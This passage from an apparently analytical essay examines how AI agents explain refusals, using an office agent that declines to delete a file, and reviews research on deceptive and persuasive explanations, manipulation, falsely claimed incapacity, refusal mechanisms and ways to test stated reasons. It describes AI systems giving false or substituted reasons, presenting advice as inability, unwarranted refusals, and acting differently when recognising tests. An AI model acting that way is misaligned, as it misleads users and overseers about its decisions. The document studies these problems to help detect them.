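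The helpful version poses the harder problem for anyone designing an objective. People made better decisions because of invented reasons, so an objective that rewarded only good decisions would have rewarded the invention too. The objective has to reward accurate beliefs separately. Someone who decides well because of false scores hasn't learned when the AI is likely to be wrong, and has no protection if the next person to choose the targets has worse intentions.

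The listener model M^H contains claims about the agent, such as "the agent thinks the copy service is running", which an explanation can correct, whereas Li and Yin's listener model is a network that only predicts how people will react. It could show that mentioning the copy service reduces objections, but not whether the worker objects less because they have learned something.

### False explanations that work as well as true ones

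*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested how much more persuasive a false verdict becomes when it comes with a false explanation. Each of 1,192 people rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI verdict and could revise their rating. About half the verdicts were wrong. One group saw only the verdict, "true" or "false", while another also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model.

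Without an explanation, a wrong verdict raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively. A refusal is also a kind of verdict that the agent can't or shouldn't do something, so a false reason may well make a mistaken refusal more believable than a plain "no".

The claim in the paper's title, that deceptive explanations are more convincing than honest ones, is less well supported. Deceptive explanations changed ratings more, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones, but Danry and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison. They measured the size of each change regardless of direction, which may favour deception because someone who already gives a true headline a 4 can move up by only one point but down by three. They had also selected the better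 explanations from GPT-3's output. The paper's example of a trivia item is also wrong, though this doesn't affect the results for headlines. It labels the statement that an aeroplane's black box is black as true, and the correct explanation that it is orange as deceptive.

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) used a newer model and measured trust. They showed 205 people 40 multiple-choice questions, each with an AI's answer and an explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what it was based on. In the roughly 65% of cases where they cited the explanation, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could easily be chance. When they cited their own knowledge, it was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

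People presumably relied on the explanation mostly when they didn't know the answer, so the experiment doesn't show that persuasive wording fools people who know it. But the experiment fairly represents the situation of someone facing a refusal, such as a worker who can't see the copy service.

Fan and colleagues also varied the style of the explanations. People generally trusted a neutral tone more than an emotional or flattering one, and they found wrong answers most convincing when the explanation sounded like an expert's. The ranking of particular combinations of styles is less reliable, because the 8,200 ratings were spread over 126 combinations. That is only about 65 ratings each, so some of the top combinations may have ranked high by chance.

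Of the three explanations of the refusal, the one that uses emotional pressure is the easiest to recognise as manipulation, but the finding about tone suggests it may also be the least effective. An agent that learns from whether people accept its explanations could well settle on a calm, technical style, and a reviewer who looked only for emotional language would miss the manipulation.

### More reliance without better decisions

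In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), every explanation supported the prediction the AI had actually made. The 320 participants each judged 20 cases, deciding either whether people earned more than a certain amount or whether students would pass a course. They saw the AI's prediction alone or with a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation by GPT-4o, and they found out after each case whether they had been right.

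Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four conditions, but people followed the AI significantly more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none. The effect was weaker for mildly persuasive explanations and weaker still for extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because people found the extreme ones unconvincing. In an unplanned analysis, much of the increase in following the AI came in cases where it was wrong, which may explain why accuracy didn't improve. People also took longest to decide after reading the extremely persuasive explanations.

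Neutral explanations led people to follow the AI more often but didn't improve accuracy. An office that measured only how often people followed the AI would have concluded that the explanations worked. The study didn't test whether participants understood the AI better.

### Why tailoring is not the problem

Tailoring an explanation to the listener also makes it understandable, so these experiments don't imply that an agent should give everyone the same one. A technician may need an error code from the copy service, while the office worker needs to know that the service makes the second copy.

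Persuading someone of a truth by showing them why it is true is not manipulation either. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which a chatbot helped people reject conspiracy theories by finding evidence that addressed each person's arguments. An agent tailors its explanation in the same way when it shows the empty backup folder to a worker who insists that a second copy exists.

But a true conclusion doesn't justify every way of leading someone to it. Suppose the copy service is down, but one monitoring tool wrongly reports that it is running. The agent has good evidence that the tool is faulty, and it hides the report because the worker might take it seriously. The worker ends up with the right belief about the service, but loses the chance to weigh the evidence and will trust the faulty tool next time.

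A more useful distinction is between knowledge of a listener that helps an agent find relevant reasons and knowledge that only helps it get its way. The first kind includes the listener's mistaken beliefs, their vocabulary and the alternative they have in mind. The second includes their dislike of conflict or readiness to feel guilty. One test is whether the agent could openly say how it chose the explanation. Saying "I mentioned the encryption because you seemed to think the file was unencrypted" is harmless, and the listener might even correct the agent. Saying "I left out the encryption because people who hear about it ask for more" would defeat the purpose of leaving it out. The test misses some cases, because pressure can work even when the listener sees it, as Klenk's example of the father shows.

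### Protecting the listener

The simplest safeguard is a warning. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments in which a total of 3,208 Americans discussed political topics with a language model instructed to change their minds. Some first read that such models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Without a warning, people's views moved an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale toward the position the model argued for. Warnings reduced this change by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). Telling people which side the model would take made no significant difference. The warnings did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI as a whole.

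This is a large effect for a few sentences of text, but the topics were political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides. A refusal usually has a correct explanation, and a warning that made the worker discount it by half could do harm, for example by leading them to decide that the agent was exaggerating and delete B3 themselves. Orchinik and Rand say that researchers still need to find out how to make people more discerning rather than just more sceptical. Marusich and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which permanent disclaimers tended to help people rely on AI appropriately, while other measures reduced overreliance but slowed decisions.

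Another possibility is to teach people to check whether an explanation's reasons support its conclusion. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less when the verdict didn't follow from the reasons given. For true headlines, the difference wasn't significant. This check would catch an agent that gave B3's size as its reason for refusing to delete it, since the file's size has nothing to do with whether the agent can delete it. It wouldn't catch "I have no access to B3", which is false but would justify the refusal if true.

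Knowledge of the subject helps people judge an explanation only if they really have that knowledge. Fan and colleagues' participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they relied on what they knew. But in Danry and colleagues' study, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation. A worker who can look at the copy service's log can judge an explanation better than one who only feels confident about how backups work.

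Opposing arguments might suit refusals particularly well. A second agent could try to show that the request is possible, or that the first agent has left out a way to make it possible. If it proposed decrypting B3, exporting a copy and then deleting the original, the worker could check the plan step by step. The second agent would need access to the same facts and a reward for finding real omissions, because an agent rewarded for persuading the worker would have the same incentive to mislead as the first. None of the experiments described here gave people a second AI that argued the other side, so it is unclear how well this would work. A second agent would also do little about a correct refusal with a false stated reason, since there would be no successful plan to find.

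Scoring explanations by the accuracy of people's later decisions directly addresses the incentive to persuade. Marusich and colleagues show that this is practical when the right answer is known, and that it can lead to a different conclusion than measuring reliance. For refusals, the office could measure whether workers can predict what the agent will do and whether they then fix the right problem. Both measures take more effort than counting complaints, and later decisions depend on much besides the explanation. A worker may fully understand the refusal and still fail to get B3 decrypted because the IT department is busy.

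Checking outcomes alone isn't enough, because an explanation can be helpful even when it's made up, as Li and Yin's invented scores were. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separately measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques and how much it changes people's beliefs and behaviour. Its experiments cover public policy, finance and health in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. An office could do the same on a small scale by checking a sample of explanations for false claims, misleading omissions and pressure, and following up on what workers did next.

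Carroll and colleagues discuss a more direct remedy, which is to design a system to ignore its influence on certain parts of a person's state, such as beliefs or moods. An agent that explains refusals can't ignore beliefs altogether, because its job is to correct them. But it could choose its explanation using only M^R and its estimate of the worker's beliefs, and never learn whether the worker complained. The office would still want to see the complaints, since some will come from workers who have noticed that the agent is wrong.

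## Refusals by language models and how to check the reasons they give

If its agent is a planner, the office can check the agent's explanations against M^R, which contains every fact, rule and action behind the decision. A language model that refuses to delete B3 has no such file. Its refusal comes from its training, its instructions and whatever it has read during the task, and it generates the reason it gives in the same way. That reason may describe what led to the refusal, or it may just be text that usually follows "I can't".

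### No written model

The office can read the instructions it gave the agent, the list of tools the agent may use, and the log of what each tool returned. But nobody can simply read how the model turns all this into a decision. That depends on billions of numbers adjusted during training, and they don't include an entry for "deletion requires a second copy".

A developer's published rules describe how it wants its models to behave, which may differ from how they do behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presented an earlier version of its Model Spec as covering all the reasons for which its models should refuse. However, *SpecEval* (2025) compared 16 models from six developers with their developers' own specifications, using each developer's own models as judges, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws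 on Reuters, OpenAI acknowledged in October 2026 that its current models did not yet fully reflect the latest Spec. Even if a rule in the Spec fits a particular refusal, it may therefore have played no part in it.

Some refusals also depend on a guess about the person's intent. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, which introduces a training method used for GPT-5, gives the example of someone who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. They may be planning a display, doing a school project or building explosives. Older training centred on refusal, whereas this method aims for the most helpful reply that stays within safety limits. If the model withholds something, the disputed fact is the person's intent. This belongs to the human's own view, so the person knows it best, but someone building explosives has a reason to lie about it.

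### "Cannot" and "should not" in practice

The wording of a refusal is the obvious place to look for the reasons behind it. For their study of "cannot" and "should not" refusals, von Recum and colleagues collected 8,650 examples from public datasets, more than half of them from a collection of real chatbot conversations, and sorted them into 16 categories. In a "cannot" refusal, the model lacks, for example, a skill, information, or the ability to produce the right kind of output. A "should not" refusal is based on grounds such as privacy, the law, or the instructions of the developer who deployed the model.

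Sometimes a model can't fulfill a request and shouldn't fulfill it even if it could, as when someone asks a text-only model for a gruesome image. The model can truthfully reply that it can't produce images, which is enough to justify the refusal. But the person may then take the request to a model that can produce images, only to find that it refuses too.

The labellers assigned only one category each to 72.4% of the refusals, but they were checking suggestions from GPT-4o, which may have made the refusals look easier to classify than they are. When four people labelled 501 refusals without seeing any suggestions, all four agreed on a category in only 27% of cases, and in 10.2% they used at least four different categories. The researchers had deliberately picked unusual examples for this test, so agreement on ordinary refusals is probably higher. But they also attribute the disagreement to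 the many refusals that gave no explicit reason, which left the labellers to infer one from the request.

These labels record what a refusal appears to be about, which may differ from what caused it. We also learn little from them about refusals based on the developer's instructions, a kind that matters a lot for an office agent. Public datasets seldom include those instructions, so the researchers found few such refusals and excluded them from their later tests.

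### One direction for both kinds of refusal

Researchers can also look inside the model. A language model processes a prompt in layers, and its internal state after each layer is a long list of numbers that researchers can treat as a point in space. Subtracting the state for one prompt from the state for another gives the direction between the two points.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, used this method to compare refusals from ignorance with refusals on safety grounds. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts with closely matched topics and wording. One prompt in each set is unanswerable, such as a request for the phone number of somebody who doesn't exist. Another is a request the model should decline, such as one for a real person's private number. Each has a twin that the model should answer. At every layer, the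 researchers calculated

knowledge direction = average of (state for the unanswerable prompt − state for its answerable twin)

safety direction = average of (state for the forbidden prompt − state for its harmless twin).

They tested three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a version of each that they had trained further to refuse in both situations. They compared the two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where it was highest. The paper also reports that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction lies along a shared direction, but this isn't further evidence because it follows arithmetically from the similarity (√((1 + 0.70)/2) ≈ 0.92).

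The two kinds of refusal overlap unevenly. A simple classifier trained to detect safety refusals also detected knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals detected safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. Signals specific to one kind of refusal became prominent only in the last few layers, where the knowledge direction was associated with words such as "based" and "presently", and the safety direction with words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues call this pattern "commit-then-specify" because the model first commits to refusing and then settles on the grounds.

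If this is right, whether a refusal is worded as "I can't" or "I mustn't" is weak evidence of what caused it. In one example, the researchers kept the prompt the same and added the component specific to knowledge or to safety to the model's internal state. The knowledge component shifted the stated reason towards uncertainty, while the safety component shifted it towards safety.

The researchers measured the internal states at the end of the prompt, so both the commitment to refuse and the grounds for it were present before the model wrote anything. The late split therefore doesn't show that models make up their reasons afterwards. Earlier layers may also contain information about the grounds in a form that this method misses. The classifiers' results were lopsided from the early layers onwards, which would be odd if the two kinds of refusal were still identical there. The projections used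 to find the late split also depend on the size of the internal states, which usually grows towards the last layers.

The prompts were also unusually clear-cut, because the researchers kept only sets where all six models refused and answered as intended. This excluded borderline requests, where knowing the real reason for a refusal would be most useful. The researchers found the same pattern in two newer models, but each test used a single prompt. An office agent that refuses after reading several logs may work differently.

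### False claims of incapacity

The lie "I have no access to B3" was possible for a planner only if someone removed its honesty condition, but a language model might generate the same statement without anyone having designed it to.

*State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) describes a possible case from a single 86-turn conversation. The model analysed other companies, institutions and even fictional organisations. When asked about its own provider or its provider's policies, it repeatedly replied that the function was "not available" or that it couldn't judge without internal documents. The second reason is suspicious because the model presumably had no internal documents from the other companies either. Lee calls the pattern "learned incapacity", by analogy with learned helplessness, in which people or animals stop trying after repeated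 experiences they couldn't control.

The study shows how to look for such claims but not how common they are. A model's earlier refusals stay in the text it reads later, so one refusal in a long conversation may make the next more likely. Lee makes no claim about the cause and allows that the pattern may come from legitimate concerns about safety or liability.

The harassment scenario in *Trilemma* gives stronger evidence of a mismatch, because the researchers knew the real reason and most of the agents gave a different one. But those agents had a secret to protect, so the result can't be applied to ordinary refusals.

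A model can give the wrong reason for a refusal without lying. To lie, it would have to represent the real reason and state another. It may instead have no access to what produced the refusal and offer a plausible guess, much as an onlooker would. A wrong guess is no better for the worker than a lie, because they may still restart a copy service that had nothing to do with the decision.

### Four checks, starting with a planner

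The worker can test a stated reason by asking four questions:

1. Is each stated fact true?
2. Are the facts enough to justify the refusal, given what the worker already knows?
3. Does the refusal lapse when the fact changes?
4. Did the agent leave out anything that mattered to the decision?

For a planner, a program can check most of this. Suppose the planner's minimally complete explanation (MCE) to the worker is that B3 has no second copy and the copy service is down. The program confirms that both facts are in M^R, but someone still has to look at the backup folder and the service's log to confirm that M^R is right. The program then adds the two facts to the worker's model and confirms that they leave no way to delete B3. An unsolvability certificate can separately show that the agent's own model contains no plan.

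For the third check, the worker restarts the copy service and asks again. The planner should now copy B3 and delete the original. The office can also run this check without touching the real service, by changing one entry in a duplicate of M^R. Changing each fact in turn shows that the planner no longer refuses if a second copy appears, if the service restarts or if someone decrypts B3. It still refuses if the office loses its licence. The three facts that change the outcome are the ones in the minimally monotonic explanation (MME).

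| Stated reason | True? | Sufficient for this worker? | Lapses when the fact changes? | Complete on what mattered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second copy, service down (MCE) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, it omits the encryption |
| No second copy, service down, file encrypted (MME) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "I have no access to B3" | No | Yes | No, a new grant of access changes nothing | No |
| "B3 is a large file" (supposing it is) | Yes | No | No | No |

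A true reason can fail the third check when there is more than one obstacle, such as when the copy service is both down and out of storage. The worker should ask about other obstacles before concluding that the agent lied. With a planner, a program can find them by computing an excuse, as Göbelbecker and colleagues do.

### The same checks on a language model

Now suppose that a language-model agent refuses and gives the worker the same two facts.

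The first check is almost as easy as before. The worker can look at the backup folder and the copy service's log. They should also check that the agent made the call it describes, because a language model can write "I checked the service" without having done so.

The second check is harder because there is no complete list of the agent's possible actions. But this office has only two ways to make a second copy, so the worker can check both by hand or have someone write them down for a planner. In a refusal on ethical grounds, the problem may be the rule. If the agent says only that a request would be "harmful", nobody can tell whether the facts are enough to justify refusing. The worker can ask it to name the rule and the facts that bring the request under it, which at least gives them something specific to test.

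The third check takes the most care because a language model can respond differently to the same request on different occasions. Suppose the agent refuses 80% of the time whether or not the copy service is running. It would comply one time in five after a restart, and the worker would then wrongly conclude that the service had been the obstacle. If the agent complied in five separate conversations after the restart, chance would be a poor explanation, because five compliances in a row would happen only 0.2⁵ = 0.032% of the time.

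The agent may also give in because the worker has asked twice, or because the worker claims the service is back. The office can tell these possibilities apart by running each of the following tests in a new conversation.

| What changes | What the agent should do if its stated reason was the operative one |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Refuse again |
| The worker insists | Refuse again |
| The worker wrongly says the service is back | Try the service, find it down and refuse |
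| The office loses its export licence | Refuse again |
| The service restarts | Copy B3, then delete the original |

The office should run each test several times, using dummy files because it can't undo a deletion. The files need to look real, since an agent that recognises a test may act differently.

Suppose the agent still refuses after the restart and now says that it doesn't have permission to delete files. There may have been two obstacles, or the agent may produce a new reason whenever someone removes the last one. To find out, the worker can ask beforehand, "If the copy service came back, would you delete B3, or is something else stopping you?" If the agent says it would delete the file and then doesn't, its account of its own refusal was wrong. The worker should ask in one conversation and run the test in another, because a model that can see its earlier answer may simply act to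 match it. A correct prediction is enough for the worker to decide whether to restart the service, but it doesn't prove that the agent has insight into itself, since it could have worked out the answer from the office rules, as anyone else might.

For the fourth check, there is no M^R to compare the explanation with. The office can instead vary things the agent didn't mention, such as who is asking, how they word the request and what the file is called. If the agent deletes the file for a manager but refuses a trainee and blames the copy service, the trainee's position mattered and the agent left it out. Lee's conversation was an informal test of this kind, in which the subject changed but the task stayed similar.

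Such tests can show that an explanation leaves something out, but they can't show that it is complete. Trying every combination of ten yes-or-no features would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the request. Changing one feature at a time takes only 11 versions, or 220 runs if the office repeats each one 20 times, but this will miss features that matter only in combination and any that nobody thought to vary.

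The office could avoid some of this work by building the second-copy rule into the deletion tool instead of leaving the decision to the language model. The tool would block any deletion that breaks the rule and log which condition failed. Before the worker reads the agent's explanation, a program could compare it with the log, which would be a small M^R. This works only for rules that the office can write down precisely. The language model might also refuse before it calls the tool, and the log would not show why.

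### What interpretability adds

Interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of AI models, could help most with the fourth check, because it may reveal influences that nobody thought to test.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 Anthropic paper summarised by RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, found that Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can report on and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. This may explain why models misreport their reasons. Claude may only be able to guess why it refused if the refusal started in the automatic processing, but an accurate answer is at least possible if the refusal passed through the representations it can report on.

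In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text was proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

For the refusal to delete B3, a translation might include something like "this user may be trying to destroy evidence", while the agent tells the worker only about the copy service. That would be a useful lead, but the translation is also generated text and may be wrong. Even if it is right, the suspicion may not have affected the decision. The office would therefore need to run the third check, for example by adding a harmless explanation for the deletion to the request and seeing whether the agent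 complies while the copy service is still down. If it refuses again, the suspicion probably made little difference.

Most offices couldn't obtain such a translation because it requires access to the model's internal activity, which usually only the developer has if the model is closed. An office can restart the copy service and ask again without any special access.

### Developers' rules on declining openly

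Zvi Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes the passage on refusals from *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to think and behave. According to the passage, Claude may keep its reasons for declining to itself if it judges this prudent, but "it should be transparent about the fact that it isn't helping". When it helps with only part of a task, it should either do its best or make clear where it is falling short. It must not give a worse answer while implying that it can do no better. This seems to rule out the deliberately vague replies that people in Zheng and colleagues' experiment preferred to open refusals.

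OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current Spec on October 29, 2026. The Spec organises its guidance around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". A model that falsely claimed to have no access to B3 would go against both the honesty value and this section.

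OpenAI has also tried to make reasons available in advance by publishing its rules. Its *Model Spec* (October 2025) presents the document itself as the company's main form of transparency. OpenAI promises further disclosure when it adapts its models' behaviour in significant ways, for instance because of local laws. It encourages outside developers to be equally open but doesn't require it, so a worker who had read the whole Spec might still know nothing about the instructions their office agent was following.

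Anthropic's passage ensures that the worker knows the agent has refused, but they may not learn why. A published list gives them the possible reasons, but they have to work out which one applied. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. A refusal that rests on a judgement about what a good agent would do is harder to check than one based on a rule, because someone can compare a request with the rule's wording to see whether the rule covers it.

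The October update is also relevant to refusals that are really advice. Mowshowitz explains that OpenAI wants its models to point out consequences a user may have overlooked but leave the decision to the user. An agent that merely thinks it unwise to delete B3 today should therefore say so and let the worker decide. If it says it can't delete the file, it falsely presents its advice as an inability. Under the update, models should also make their actions easy to understand and flag disagreements, which would help a reviewer spot such cases.

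Even a model that perfectly follows rules against deception can still give the wrong reason for a refusal, because a sincere mistake isn't deliberate deception.

### When the agent can't give the full reason

Suppose B3 is evidence in a confidential investigation, and a legal hold forbids deleting it. The copy service is also down. The agent could reply in several ways.

| Reply | What it does | What the worker may do next |
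|---|---|---|
| "B3 is evidence in an investigation of your manager" | Gives the full reason and breaks a confidence | Warn the manager |
| "A confidentiality rule applies. Ask the legal department." | Gives the kind of reason | Contact the legal department |
| "I won't delete B3, and I can't say why" | Openly withholds the reason | Ask someone with more authority |
| "The copy service is down" | Substitutes a true reason for the operative one | Restart the service, to no effect |
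| "I have no access to B3" | Gives a false reason | Ask the IT department for access, to no effect |

The second and third replies fail the fourth check, but they do so openly. The fourth reply passes the first check, and may also pass the second if the worker doesn't know about the hold and has no other route in mind. It fails the third check as soon as someone restarts the service.

The strongest argument for giving a false reason is that silence can reveal the secret. If the agent withholds its reason only when there is a legal hold, everyone will soon learn what its silence means. It can reduce this problem by giving the same reply when it refuses for other reasons. Suppose five files are under a hold, and the agent also withholds its reasons for refusing to delete 45 others. A worker who gets this reply then has only a 5/50 = 10% chance of having found a held file. However, people asking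 about the other 45 files don't get explanations that the agent could safely have given. An office might accept this for a small set of sensitive folders, but withholding the reason for every refusal would defeat the purpose of explaining refusals.

Explaining a refusal can also be hazardous, because saying exactly which step makes a procedure dangerous could teach someone how to carry it out. Naming only the kind of risk is usually safer, and it lets an innocent person rephrase the request or look for qualified help. Such an explanation is poor by the standard of model reconciliation, because the person's updated model may still contain no reason why their particular request is dangerous. The agent should say that it is leaving out details on purpose, so the person doesn't mistake a vague answer for a complete one.

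If the agent withholds its reason from the worker, someone else can still check it. The agent could give the worker a reference number and send the details to a reviewer in the legal department. The reviewer can confirm that the hold exists and covers B3, then use a dummy file to test whether the agent would comply without the hold. For a language model, the record should contain the request, the agent's instructions and the results from its tools, all saved at the time of the refusal. Any reason the model writes for the reviewer is also generated text, so it needs the same checks as a reason given to the worker.
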